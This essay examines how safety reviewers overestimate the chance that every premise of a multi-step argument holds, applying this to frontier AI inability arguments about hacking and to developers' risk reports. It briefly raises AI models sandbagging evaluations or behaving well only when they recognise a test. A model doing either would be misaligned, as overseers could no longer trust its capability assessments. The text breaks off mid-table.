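Researchers could give safety engineers realistic arguments with two, four or seven premises. The engineers would estimate the probability of the first premise, of each later premise given that the earlier ones hold, and of all the premises holding together. The signed error is the joint estimate minus the product of the other estimates. For example, if an engineer gives 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97 for four premises, the product is 0.85, so a joint estimate of 0.93 would be 0.08 too high. Because the later estimates are conditional, dependence between the premises can't explain the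 difference.

Estimating the premises first might change the joint estimate, so half the engineers should give the joint estimate first. If joint estimates hardly fall as the number of premises grows, professionals probably share the bias. If they fall about as much as the product of the individual estimates, the experiments with marbles and jurors are a poor guide to safety reviews.

This comparison tests only consistency. To test accuracy, researchers would need arguments whose premises they could check, perhaps about small programs in which they had planted faults. If every premise held in 70 of 100 arguments and the engineers' joint estimates averaged 85%, the gap of 15 points would be about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). With only 20 arguments, the same gap would be about one and a half times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.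 The engineers would also need practice examples that showed how often faults occurred. Otherwise, their error would depend partly on how many faults the researchers planted.

The same experiment could separate the other pressures. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to write or review the arguments, and pay some of the writers a bonus if reviewers accepted their argument. Confirmation bias and a stake in the outcome should mainly raise the estimates for single premises, while errors in combining those estimates would make the joint estimate differ from their product.

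Graydon and Holloway suggest two further tests for methods of calculating confidence, and both would also suit human reviewers. One is whether different people reach similar results for the same argument. The other is whether systems with higher confidence ratings have fewer accidents, but this is hard to check because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

Before the full experiment is run, a developer could ask its own reviewers for component, conditional and joint estimates the next time they assess a safety case. Many might object to giving numbers, but the answers would show whether their joint estimates tend to be higher than their other estimates imply.

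## How the bias would inflate confidence in an AI inability argument

One can calculate how the bias would affect a particular argument, even without an experiment on professional assessors. The best-documented candidate is an inability argument about hacking. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues, lays it out claim by claim, and Barrett and colleagues later assigned example probabilities to part of it.

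### From the top claim to the premises

The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide it by type of attack. The developer claims that the model, even without safeguards, would not make attackers more capable of the kinds of attack hackers already use. It also claims that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer can't test for attacks nobody has thought of, so it supports the second claim with plans to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary.

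For known attacks, the developer lists *risk models*, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker has some technical training but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks. The attacker uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy supply. The developer claims that the AI would not raise the attacker to the level of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to examine at least the easiest risk models, because an AI that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

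The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the attack. In the example, these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The developer also needs a threshold score that separates the non-expert's level from the apprentice's. A low score supports the top claim only if the tasks and threshold were suitable and the testers got the model to perform as well as it could.

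With one risk model, one set of tasks and one way of testing, the template has eleven claims that Goemans and colleagues don't break down further.

| Claim | Support in the template |
|---|---|
| The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack | Plans for monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting down |
| Known and new kinds of attack together cover every attack | True by definition |
| The developer chose the right risk models | Other organisations' research, outside checks |
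| The tasks predict real hacking ability | Experiments, expert opinion |
| The threshold matches real attackers' skill | Experiments, expert opinion |
| No other feature of the tasks matters | None |
| The way of testing suits the risk model | Expert opinion |
| The model scored below the threshold | Test results, independent review |
| The testers tried hard enough | Test records, audits, fine-tuning |
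| The model did not sandbag | Fine-tuning, trends across similar models |
| Nothing else could have hidden an ability | None |

Ten of these claims are uncertain, and each further risk model adds more. Two of the ten have no evidence because Goemans and colleagues leave them as assumptions. An assessor working through the evidence has nothing to examine for these two and may forget to doubt them, in effect giving each a probability of one. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

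The template also treats each claim as binary. A claim with enough evidence counts as 100% true, so the assessor ignores any remaining doubt when judging the claim above it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers would in practice have varying levels of confidence. They suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying these probabilities up through the argument.

### A fragment with probabilities

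Barrett and colleagues did this for a fragment of the argument about new kinds of attack. Its conclusion is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect one and take the model offline. This requires the monitoring system to detect every new kind of attack within one day, and the developer to revise the safety case within five more days and shut the model down within a day of the safety case failing. The fragment is about the developer's plans rather than the model's abilities, but its premises combine in the same way as those of an inability argument.

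For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.43. But each claim has a side condition. For example, a successful test of the emergency shutdown is good evidence only if the test resembled a real emergency. These side conditions have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A fourth side condition, that no time passes between the three stages, has a probability of 0.8. The product of all seven figures is 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The side conditions, which are easy to overlook, cut the result by more than half.

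The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower limit of zero. The upper limit is 0.6, the probability of the weakest claim.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how likely each of the seven components would have to be for the conclusion to reach 95%. If all seven are equally likely, each must be about 99.3% likely, whether one multiplies the probabilities or adds up the doubts. They think developers would find this extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. Even 95% might not be enough where the possible harm is severe. They caution that their result applies to an argument in which every component is necessary and independent. Several lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

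An assessor who averaged the premises' probabilities would be satisfied once each premise had a 5% chance of being false, about seven times the correct limit of 0.7%. Barrett and colleagues hope that confidence figures can help developers judge when they have done enough safety work, but figures produced by averaging could lead developers to stop too early.

### The bias applied to seven premises

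The probabilities in the fragment are low, so a developer would not release a model based on such an argument. The bias is more dangerous when every premise looks likely to hold, as in the following invented example.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model scored below the threshold | 0.97 |
| The threshold matches real attackers' skill | 0.95 |
| The model did not sandbag | 0.95 |
| The risk models include the easiest attacks | 0.92 |
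| The tasks predict real hacking ability | 0.90 |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | 0.90 |
| New tools will not add the missing skill before the next review | 0.85 |

If the premises are independent, the chance that all seven hold is about 0.55. Depending on how they are linked, it could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.85.

The weighted-average formula from the marble experiments covers only two components. One way to extend it is to give the lowest premise a weight of 0.8 and the mean of the other six a weight of 0.2:

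0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.87

The assessor's 87% estimate that every premise holds is higher than the 85% probability of the weakest premise, so no correlation between the premises could justify it. The assessor would put the chance that at least one premise fails at 13%, but it is at least 15%, and it is 45% if the premises are independent.

Nobody has tested this extension from two components to seven. People might instead combine two premises, then combine the result with a third, and so on, which gives 0.86 if the premises run from strongest to weakest and 0.92 if they run the other way. Both figures are also above the upper limit, but this follows from the arithmetic of averaging and is not evidence that people would give estimates that high for seven premises. The closest evidence is Irvine's experiment with house buyers, in which estimates for four elements were no lower than those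 for two.

The size of the error depends on how people combine probabilities.

| Way of combining the seven premises | Joint estimate | Implied chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.55 | 45% |
| Noise, with an error rate of 0.09 | 0.54 | 46% |
| Product plus 0.18, the Basel students' first-round error for pairs | 0.73 | 27% |
| Taking the weakest premise | 0.85 | 15% |
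| Weighted average | 0.87 | 13% |
| Simple average | 0.92 | 8% |

If the noise theory is right, there is almost no inflation here, but if people average the premises' probabilities, they miss most of the risk that the argument fails.

An estimate of 0.73 would be harder to challenge than one of 0.87, because links between the premises could justify it.

### Where inflation can enter

The people who draft a safety case decide how finely to divide it, and the bias can enter through a premise that combines several others. In the template, for example, the claim that the tasks are adequate depends on three other claims. If the three are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the combined claim has a probability of 0.86, but an expert who averages the three probabilities will give it 0.95.

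Multiplying the probabilities correctly afterwards can't fix this. If an argument has seven such premises, an assessor who multiplies the expert's seven figures will get 0.70, while the true joint probability of all 21 underlying claims is 0.34. Dividing the premises further would reveal the problem, but it would also make the argument look weaker than a rival argument with fewer and vaguer premises.

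Barrett and colleagues offer drafters a checklist for finding weaknesses. It includes questions about confirmation bias, overconfidence, anchoring, groupthink and the planning fallacy. None of them is about whether confidence in the conclusion reflects the number of premises.

Reviewers are supposed to correct the drafters' mistakes. Barrett and colleagues compare the drafters to a defence lawyer, who argues one side as strongly as possible, and the reviewers to a prosecutor. They expect the two sides' biases to cancel out or at least correct each other. They give some support for this by describing an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

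This should work well against biases that come from wanting a particular verdict. But if drafters and reviewers both tend to average the premises' probabilities, they will err in the same direction. A reviewer who wants to find fault may still underestimate the chance that at least one of many premises is false, as people did with Fischhoff's twelve spinners.

Dividing the work among specialists can hide the problem further. Suppose seven reviewers each check the premise they know best and are left with 5% doubt about it. None has much reason to object, and unless someone is responsible for calculating the combined doubt, the developer may learn only that all seven were satisfied.

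A similar loss of uncertainty can happen with Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues applied. When the evidence for a claim is strong enough, assessors treat the claim as true for the logical part of the review. The method also includes a separate probability calculation and a check of remaining doubts, which can restore the uncertainty. A developer that did only the logical part would treat each accepted claim as certain.

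Confidence can also rise when the executives who decide on release read the summary. Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with at least four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. In their example the calculated confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. But an executive who averages the ratings might let good ones for the evidence and the argument offset the low confidence.

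The executive may also receive a signed statement from the evaluator. In an example that Barrett and colleagues base on a suggestion by Bloomfield and Rushby, the evaluator judges, without giving a probability, that the system satisfies the safety claim. The evaluator also confirms having understood the system, looked for doubts and dealt with biases.

### Why averaging hides the depth of an argument

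A safety argument usually has several levels, and someone has to combine the claims at each level. Suppose every claim above the bottom level rests on three claims from the level below, and the premises at the bottom are independent, each with a 0.95 probability of being true.

| Levels below the top claim | Premises at the bottom | Multiplying at each level | Averaging at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
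| 1 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

With multiplication, confidence falls as the argument gets deeper. With averaging, it stays the same.

The same thing happens in the fragment about detecting attacks. An assessor who used the weighted average to combine each claim with its side condition, and then to combine the results, would get 0.67 for the conclusion, compared with 0.17 by multiplication.

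Averaging could also lead a developer to work on the wrong problems. Barrett and colleagues calculated how much the conclusion's probability would rise from 0.17 if the developer could dispel either of two doubts. The first is that past attackers have gone unnoticed for weeks. Without this doubt, the probability of the monitoring claim would rise from 0.6 to 0.85, and that of the conclusion to 0.25. The second comes from evidence that managers under pressure to keep the system online have not followed the shutdown procedure. Without this doubt, the probability of the shutdown claim would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and that of the conclusion to 0.20.

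If the assessor averages, removing the doubt about monitoring would raise the conclusion from 0.67 to 0.74. Removing the doubt about shutdown would leave it at 0.67, because lower figures dominate the average at both levels. This assessor would therefore see almost no reason to investigate whether managers would shut the system down.

Clarissa, a tool for building safety cases with Assurance 2.0, calculates the sum of doubts for each claim and colours the claims according to the result. Readers can then see how confidence changes from the lowest claims to the top one, provided that the starting figures are sound and nobody has overridden the calculation, which the method allows.

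### What developers state about their own models

OpenAI can no longer use the cyber inability argument for its strongest models. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, defines levels of dangerous capability that include High and Critical. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. It later announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Shortly after that, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

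OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions: it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. To claim that a model is below this level, a developer has to show that it meets neither condition.

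A model reaches the dangerous level if it has either ability, so the inability argument must show that it lacks both. If an assessor is 90% sure that a model lacks each ability, the chance that it lacks both is between 80% and 90%. It is probably near the top of that range, because the two abilities require many of the same skills. If any one of many unrelated abilities were enough to reach the dangerous level, the chance that the model lacks all of them would be much further below 90%.

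OpenAI still makes inability claims in other fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, contains separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities and for High capability in AI self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rates both models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High in self-improvement. OpenAI is therefore claiming that neither model is Critical in biology and chemistry and that Sol is below High in self-improvement. These ratings show whether OpenAI thinks a model has reached a capability threshold, but not how likely OpenAI thinks that judgment is to be wrong.

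Google DeepMind was still making an inability claim about hacking in February 2026, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). In an extract that ConductAtlas reproduces, the company reported that the model had reached its alert threshold for cyber capabilities but did not help attackers enough to reach the critical level. Once a model has passed an alert threshold, the developer can't rely only on the model having failed its tests. It also has to judge how far the test results are from real danger, so the premises about tasks and thresholds matter more.

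Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. For Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, it also estimated the harm that could result if the model helped people attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called these estimates highly uncertain and used them to decide which scenarios to study first. An estimate of harm doesn't measure the probability that every premise of a safety argument holds, so it could be accurate even if the company were overconfident in its argument.

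Anthropic relies on safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in those fields, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic still made inability claims about the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In their September 2026 system card, it judged with some uncertainty that they fell short of CB-2, one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It also judged them to be well below human researchers in AI research and development.

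The clearest example of separately rated claims is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Part of it covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic makes an inability claim when it says its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. It also rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and its own analysis of threats as "sufficient". After rating these and other claims, it gives an overall assessment of the risk.

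Not all of these claims have to be true together. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, and gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the basis of each. The reasons appear to support the conclusion separately, so together they can justify more confidence than any one alone, which would be a mistake if the conclusion needed all four. The danger is that they share a weakness, for example if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The claim that the analysis of threats is sufficient is more like a necessary premise, because an unlisted threat could cause the harm even if the other claims were true of every listed one.

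Anthropic also judges some models by comparison with earlier ones. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic had previously assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. Such an argument holds only if both the comparison and the earlier verdict are right. An assessor who treats the earlier verdict as settled will count only the doubt about the comparison.

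By September, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. When an early assessment becomes less certain, so does every later one that relies on it, although this does not show that the comparison for Opus 5 was wrong. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment.

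Because these verdicts are words or categories, outsiders who suspect the bias can't measure it. Suppose a developer's conclusion needs five independent claims, and the developer considers each one "unlikely" to be false. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, the probability that all five claims hold is 77%. If it means 20%, the probability is 33%. The developer could describe the risk that the whole argument fails as "unlikely" in both cases, and readers would have no figures to challenge it with.

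## Ways of asking that reduce the bias

When a developer asks for figures instead of words like "unlikely", the *elicitation format*, meaning the way someone asks for a probability and records the answer, can change the size of the overestimation. In one experiment, a simple change of format cut the overestimation by more than half. Most of the tests used marbles, invented people or medical examples, so it is uncertain how well these formats would work on safety arguments.

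### Keeping the single estimates in view

The easiest change is to show assessors their own estimates for each premise while they estimate the chance that all the premises hold. Nilsson and colleagues tested this kind of reminder with 41 students in their second marble experiment. Four boxes on a screen held different shares of coloured marbles, from 25% to 85%. In each of three rounds, the students watched 100 marbles come out of each box and estimated the chance of drawing a coloured one. They then estimated the chances of 15 pairs of draws, such as a coloured marble from the green box and a white one from the red box. During this step, 20 of the students could see their single-draw estimates on the boxes, while the other 21 had to remember theirs. All the students earned more for more accurate answers.

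The students who relied on memory overestimated the chances of pairs by 0.20 on average, while those who could see their estimates overestimated them by 0.08. The second group also ranked the pairs more accurately, with a correlation of 0.71 between their estimates and the true probabilities, compared with 0.38 for the first. They made conjunction errors on 41% of problems, against 58% for the first group, but that difference could be due to chance.

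Some of the improvement may have come from a difference between the groups. The students who could see their estimates were already better at judging single draws in the first round, with a typical error of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for the others. Nilsson and colleagues assigned students to the groups at random, but with so few students, one group may still have been more careful or better at the task.

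Students who multiplied the probabilities became more accurate with the display, but those who averaged them became more consistent at averaging, and so made even more conjunction errors than averagers who relied on memory. Seeing the right figures is little help to someone who combines them in the wrong way, and even a person who knows the product rule would struggle to multiply seven percentages mentally.

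Still, this format adds almost no work if assessors are already estimating the probability of each premise. A team that spreads its review over several weeks only has to write down each estimate and bring the full list to the last meeting.

### Letting a computer multiply

A developer can avoid the need for mental arithmetic by asking the assessor only about single premises. The assessor estimates the probability of the first premise, then of each later one assuming the earlier ones hold, and a computer multiplies the estimates. The third question might be: "Suppose the tasks cover the easiest attacks and are realistic. How likely is it that the testers brought out the model's full ability?" The result is always consistent with the assessor's estimates because it follows from them by the product rule.

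The marble experiment gives an idea of how much this could help. On average, students who relied on memory estimated the chances of drawing a coloured marble from the four boxes at 0.34, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.78, when the true chances were 0.25, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85. If a computer had multiplied the students' average estimates, the result for any pair of draws would have been at most about 0.05 too high. The students' own joint estimates were 0.20 too high on average, so most of their error came from combining the figures. This comparison is rough because it uses group averages and nobody in the experiment was told to multiply.

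The products would also have been too low for some pairs. The most likely pair had a true probability of 0.64, but the product of the average estimates is 0.51. People who underestimate the probability of each of several likely conditions will make the opposite error and get a product that is much too low.

Having a computer multiply the probabilities matters because many people can't do it reliably even with a calculator. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, gave 335 German students calculators and asked them for joint probabilities. In one problem, 2% of women at a screening have breast cancer, and 80% of the women with cancer test positive. Students had to multiply the two figures to find the share who have cancer and test positive, which is 1.6%. Each student answered four such questions about each scenario, and most got either all four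 right or none, which suggests that some never understood what to calculate. In an earlier study that Stegmüller and colleagues summarise, only 16% of people given a similar problem as percentages in plain text answered correctly.

The questions also have to be conditional, asking how likely each premise is if the earlier ones hold. Stegmüller and colleagues describe the case of Sally Clark, a British mother convicted of murder after two of her babies died. The court heard that about one baby in 8,500 dies of sudden infant death syndrome, and it multiplied this probability by itself to get about 1 in 72 million for two such deaths in a family. But a second death is about 4.3 times as likely after a first, which raises the probability to about 1 in 17 million. Ignoring this dependence was not the only mistake in the case, since even 1 in 17 million is not the probability that Clark was innocent.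 An assessor who answers a conditional question has to at least consider whether the premises are linked.

This format takes longer than a single overall judgment, and people may find conditional questions confusing. People who hear "suppose the tasks are realistic" may forget the supposition and give an unconditional probability. If the premises tend to be true together, the product of their answers will then be too low.

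### Counts and clearer wording

A developer could ask "In how many of 100 cases like this would all the premises hold?" instead of asking for a probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried this kind of question with the Linda problem. They described 200 women like Linda and asked students how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. Only 3 of 23 students made a conjunction error, compared with 21 of 24 in another of their experiments, where students ranked the same statements by probability.

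Part of this improvement came from asking for a number instead of a ranking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite studies by Hertwig and Chase in which conjunction errors were about 30 percentage points less common when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. The wording probably explains much of the rest. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the group of 200 women but asked for the probability that a randomly picked member was a bank teller and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller, 16 of 24 students made the error. Other researchers' results with counts varied widely. Fiedler found that counts cut the error rate from 73% to 23%, but Jones and colleagues found a drop only from 85% to 81%.

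The students in these experiments saw the single and joint questions side by side, which may have helped them notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested the effect of showing each person only one of the questions. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about what the result would be, so they designed the experiments together and Mellers collected the data. One group estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and other groups estimated how many were both bank tellers and feminists.

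The experiments used two wordings for the joint question, because "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone who is either. The other wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", is clumsier but harder to misread. In two of the experiments, people also estimated the size of other groups, such as teachers. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the version without these other groups, using 1,032 people online.

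| Average answers, out of 100 women | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other group to judge | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| No other group | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Five other groups | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| Repeat with 1,032 people, no other group | 10 | 19 | 20 |

Most of these averages break the conjunction rule. Mellers and colleagues found one exception, when people read the clearer wording and judged no other group. Kahneman suggested that people think more analytically about a question when they have nothing to compare it with. But in the larger experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the clearer wording made no difference.

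Their results for a second character were better. James is a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and people estimated that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists. Those answers don't break the conjunction rule, but the estimate of 15 was probably still too high. Another group estimated that 36 of the 100 were artists, so if being an artist had nothing to do with being a Republican, only about 7 would be both.

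Counts don't reliably make the calculation easier either. Stegmüller and colleagues gave some students the cancer problem as counts, with 200 of 10,000 women having cancer and 160 of those 200 testing positive. Counts helped when a branching diagram showed the figures starting both from the disease and from the test result. In a simple table, students did better with percentages, because they only had to find the joint probability in the table, while with counts they had to pick out two numbers and combine them.

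A model release happens only once, so an assessor would have to imagine the 100 cases. People can do this, at least in the Linda problem. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer described only Linda and then asked students to imagine 200 women like her, only 5 of 25 made a conjunction error. It is less obvious what counts as a similar case for a safety argument. One assessor might imagine earlier models from the same company, and another might imagine every model that failed the same tasks. The developer should therefore describe the imaginary group in writing. If the argument needs very high confidence, the developer should also use 1,000 cases instead of 100, because an assessor can't express 99.3% in whole cases out of 100.

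Asking for counts helps when the assessor works through the premises in order. If the first premise holds in 950 of 1,000 cases, the assessor next estimates in how many of those 950 the second also holds, and so on. The last count is the joint estimate. It can't be higher than any earlier count, and the assessor can see the count fall with each premise.

Another way to make the question clearer is to ask a different one first. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" because Linda's description would otherwise be irrelevant. They therefore gave the description another use by having some students rate how typical Linda was of each group before ranking the statements by probability. Of these students, 59% made the conjunction error, compared with 88% of those who only ranked the statements. When students had to think aloud, the rates were 27% and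 82%. A developer could ask reviewers how convincing they find an argument, record the answer, and then ask how likely it is that every premise holds. This may stop reviewers from reporting how convincing the argument is when they mean to estimate that probability.

### Asking whether at least one premise fails

An assessor could also estimate the chance that at least one premise is false, and subtracting that from one would give the chance that every premise holds. This may not reduce the bias, even though the question makes people think about what could go wrong. People in Bar-Hillel's and Fischhoff's experiments underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely things would happen, and an assessor who does the same will again overestimate the chance that every premise holds.

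Writing down each doubt with its own small probability may not solve the problem. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) found that people judge a risk to be less likely when they see its probability split among several causes, which they called the *unlikelihood effect*. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, tested this with a made-up infection that people have a 58% chance of catching from a flea bite. Some participants read that one kind of flea caused all the infections, while others read that seven kinds each caused a share, such as 8% or 10%. In a test with about 400 people, those who read about seven kinds rated the infection as less likely, by 0.70 standard deviations.

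Most people who read about seven kinds of flea still gave a rating close to 58%, but a minority gave very low ones. In another test, Ingendahl and colleagues asked people to explain their answers and found that some had averaged the seven shares, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. People who mentioned the 58% in their explanation showed no effect.

A safety assessor could make the same mistake. If seven premises each have a 5% chance of being false, the average doubt is 5%, but the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 35%. The assessor also has no equivalent of the 58%, because nobody has stated the total. In another experiment, about the risks of too little vitamin B12, people saw 21 causes that added up to 96%, but weren't shown the total. The unlikelihood effect was 1.39 standard deviations, and about 40% of the people who saw the 21 causes couldn't give their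 sum to within four percentage points.

A pie chart of the causes reduced the effect to 0.23 standard deviations for the flea bites and to 0.87 for the vitamin. The effect disappeared for the flea bites among people who first practiced on another problem, in which they read what share of a town's residents owned each make of car and worked out how many owned a car at all. In a third scenario, with causes of 46% and 40%, a similar exercise reduced the effect from 0.85 to 0.37.

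Listing possible failures can also make failure seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler's support theory generally predicts that people find an event more likely when they see the different ways it could happen. A list can remind them of causes they had overlooked, just as listing the parts of a task sometimes lengthens time estimates. Nobody in the flea experiment needed such a reminder, because the description gave the total. In a safety review, a list of doubts could reveal a forgotten problem while making every problem on it look negligible. The list is therefore worth making, as long as a computer adds up the doubts and shows the total next to them. The chance that at least one premise fails can't be higher than that total.

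### Payment, discussion and training

In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (2010), Charness, Karni and Levin gave the Linda problem to 361 students in California to measure how much payment and discussion help. Some could earn $4 for the right answer, while others got $2 whatever they answered. Some worked alone, and others could discuss the problem in twos or threes before answering individually.

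| Share who made the conjunction error | Not paid for accuracy | Paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| After talking in pairs | 48% | 13% |
| After talking in threes | 26% | 10% |

A larger group is more likely to include someone who sees the right answer. If that person always convinced the others, the unpaid error rate would have been 34% in pairs (0.58²) and 20% in threes (0.58³). The actual rates were higher, so that person apparently didn't always convince the others. The unpaid error rate for people working alone also fell from 58% to 36% when Charness and colleagues left the word "single" out of Linda's description.

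However, choosing between two statements is easier than estimating a joint probability. The answer is obvious once someone points out that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but a review team can't learn from a remark like that that its estimate of 0.85 should be 0.70. In the marble experiment, the students who relied on memory overestimated by 0.20 even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

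Paying people for accurate estimates may do little to reduce the bias, partly because fair payment rules penalize this error only lightly. A common rule deducts the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if all the premises hold and 0 if they don't. If the true probability is 0.70, someone who answers 0.70 loses 0.21 on average and someone who answers 0.85 loses 0.23. A developer also couldn't pay anyone until it knew whether every premise was true, and it might never find out.

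In a structured expert panel, a more formal kind of discussion, the experts typically write down their estimates and reasons privately, read each other's without knowing who wrote them, and revise their own. This keeps the first or most senior speaker from anchoring everyone else. An organiser then averages the final figures, which cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not an error that everyone shares. If every expert overestimates the joint probability by 0.15, the panel's average will also be 0.15 too high.

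The panel would do better to estimate the conditional probabilities and leave the multiplication to a computer. The organiser could still collect joint estimates to find out how the experts arrive at them. If two experts agree about every premise but put the joint probability at 0.70 and 0.95, one is probably multiplying and the other averaging.

Teaching people the rule seems to help less than making the task easier. Nilsson and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Crandall and Greenfield as evidence that telling people which calculation to use doesn't prevent conjunction errors. Most of the students in their own experiments had taken a statistics course and still overestimated. The exercise about car owners worked better, perhaps because people did it just before a problem with the same structure. A review could start with a similar exercise, in which reviewers guess the joint probability for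 a short practice argument with seven independent premises at 95% each, then see that it is 70%. This would take a few minutes, but the effect might not last until the next review.

### Correcting inconsistent answers afterwards

A statistician can also repair estimates that contradict each other. The assessor separately estimates the probability of each premise and the probability that all of them hold, and a program looks for the closest set of figures that obeys the rules of probability. This is called *coherence correction*, and it takes almost none of the assessor's time.

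Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.90 for the first premise, 0.95 for the second if the first holds, and 0.90 for both together. The first two figures imply a joint probability of 0.855. A program that makes the figures consistent by weighting all three equally and minimizing the sum of the squared changes will adjust them to about 0.92, 0.96 and 0.88. The figures now agree, but the program has raised the first two to fit a joint estimate that was probably too high.

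If people tend to overestimate joint probabilities, the program should give the joint estimate less weight than the others. If it gives the joint estimate no weight, the corrected figure is the product, 0.855. A program that checked only for conjunction errors would change nothing here, because the joint estimate of 0.90 isn't higher than the estimate for the first premise. The developer should keep the original answers, since the corrected ones no longer show how inconsistent the assessor was.

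### Reviewing to refute

All these formats could leave a reviewer looking mainly for reasons to accept the argument. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013) recommends that reviewers ask whether the argument is sufficient and also try to show that it is insufficient. It recommends both because a reviewer who only looks for faults could become biased against the argument.

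In one method, reviewers judge only the basic pieces of evidence, and a formula combines the results. For each piece, reviewers divide their belief into three parts that add up to one, such as 0.5 for the evidence being sufficient, 0.2 for it being insufficient and 0.3 for not knowing. This is more informative than a single figure because it separates grounds for doubt from a lack of information.

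However, the formula can bring back the original bias. When two pieces of evidence support different parts of a claim, Ayoub and colleagues take a weighted average of the ratings. In one of their examples, mathematical proofs show that a system meets three of its ten safety requirements, and tests show that it meets the other seven. If a reviewer gives the proofs and the tests each a 0.9 chance of being sufficient, the average is also 0.9. But the claim holds only if both are sufficient, and the chance of that is only 0.81 if they are independent.

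Looking for faults can uncover a weak or missing premise. One organisation in Diemert and colleagues' interviews found about 25 problems in its safety case this way. Fault-finding is less likely to correct how a reviewer combines the premises. A reviewer who tries hard to refute each of seven premises and fails each time may even become too confident that all seven are true. Fault-finding also takes more expert time than any other format, because the reviewer has to understand the system well enough to attack the argument.

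### A sheet for a four-premise argument

A developer can combine several of these formats on one page. Suppose a model has failed a set of hacking tasks and nobody disputes its score. The developer concludes that the model cannot help with serious attacks. This argument depends on the four premises in the table below.

The assessor first directly estimates the chance that all four premises hold, say 88%. This figure will show whether the assessor tends to overestimate, but the developer won't use it to decide anything. Then, for each premise in turn, the assessor writes down the strongest reason to doubt it before giving a probability.

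| Premise | Strongest reason for doubt | Chance it holds if the earlier ones do | Chance that all so far hold | Chance that this is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover the easiest attacks | No power-grid specialist on the red team | 94% | 94% | 6% |
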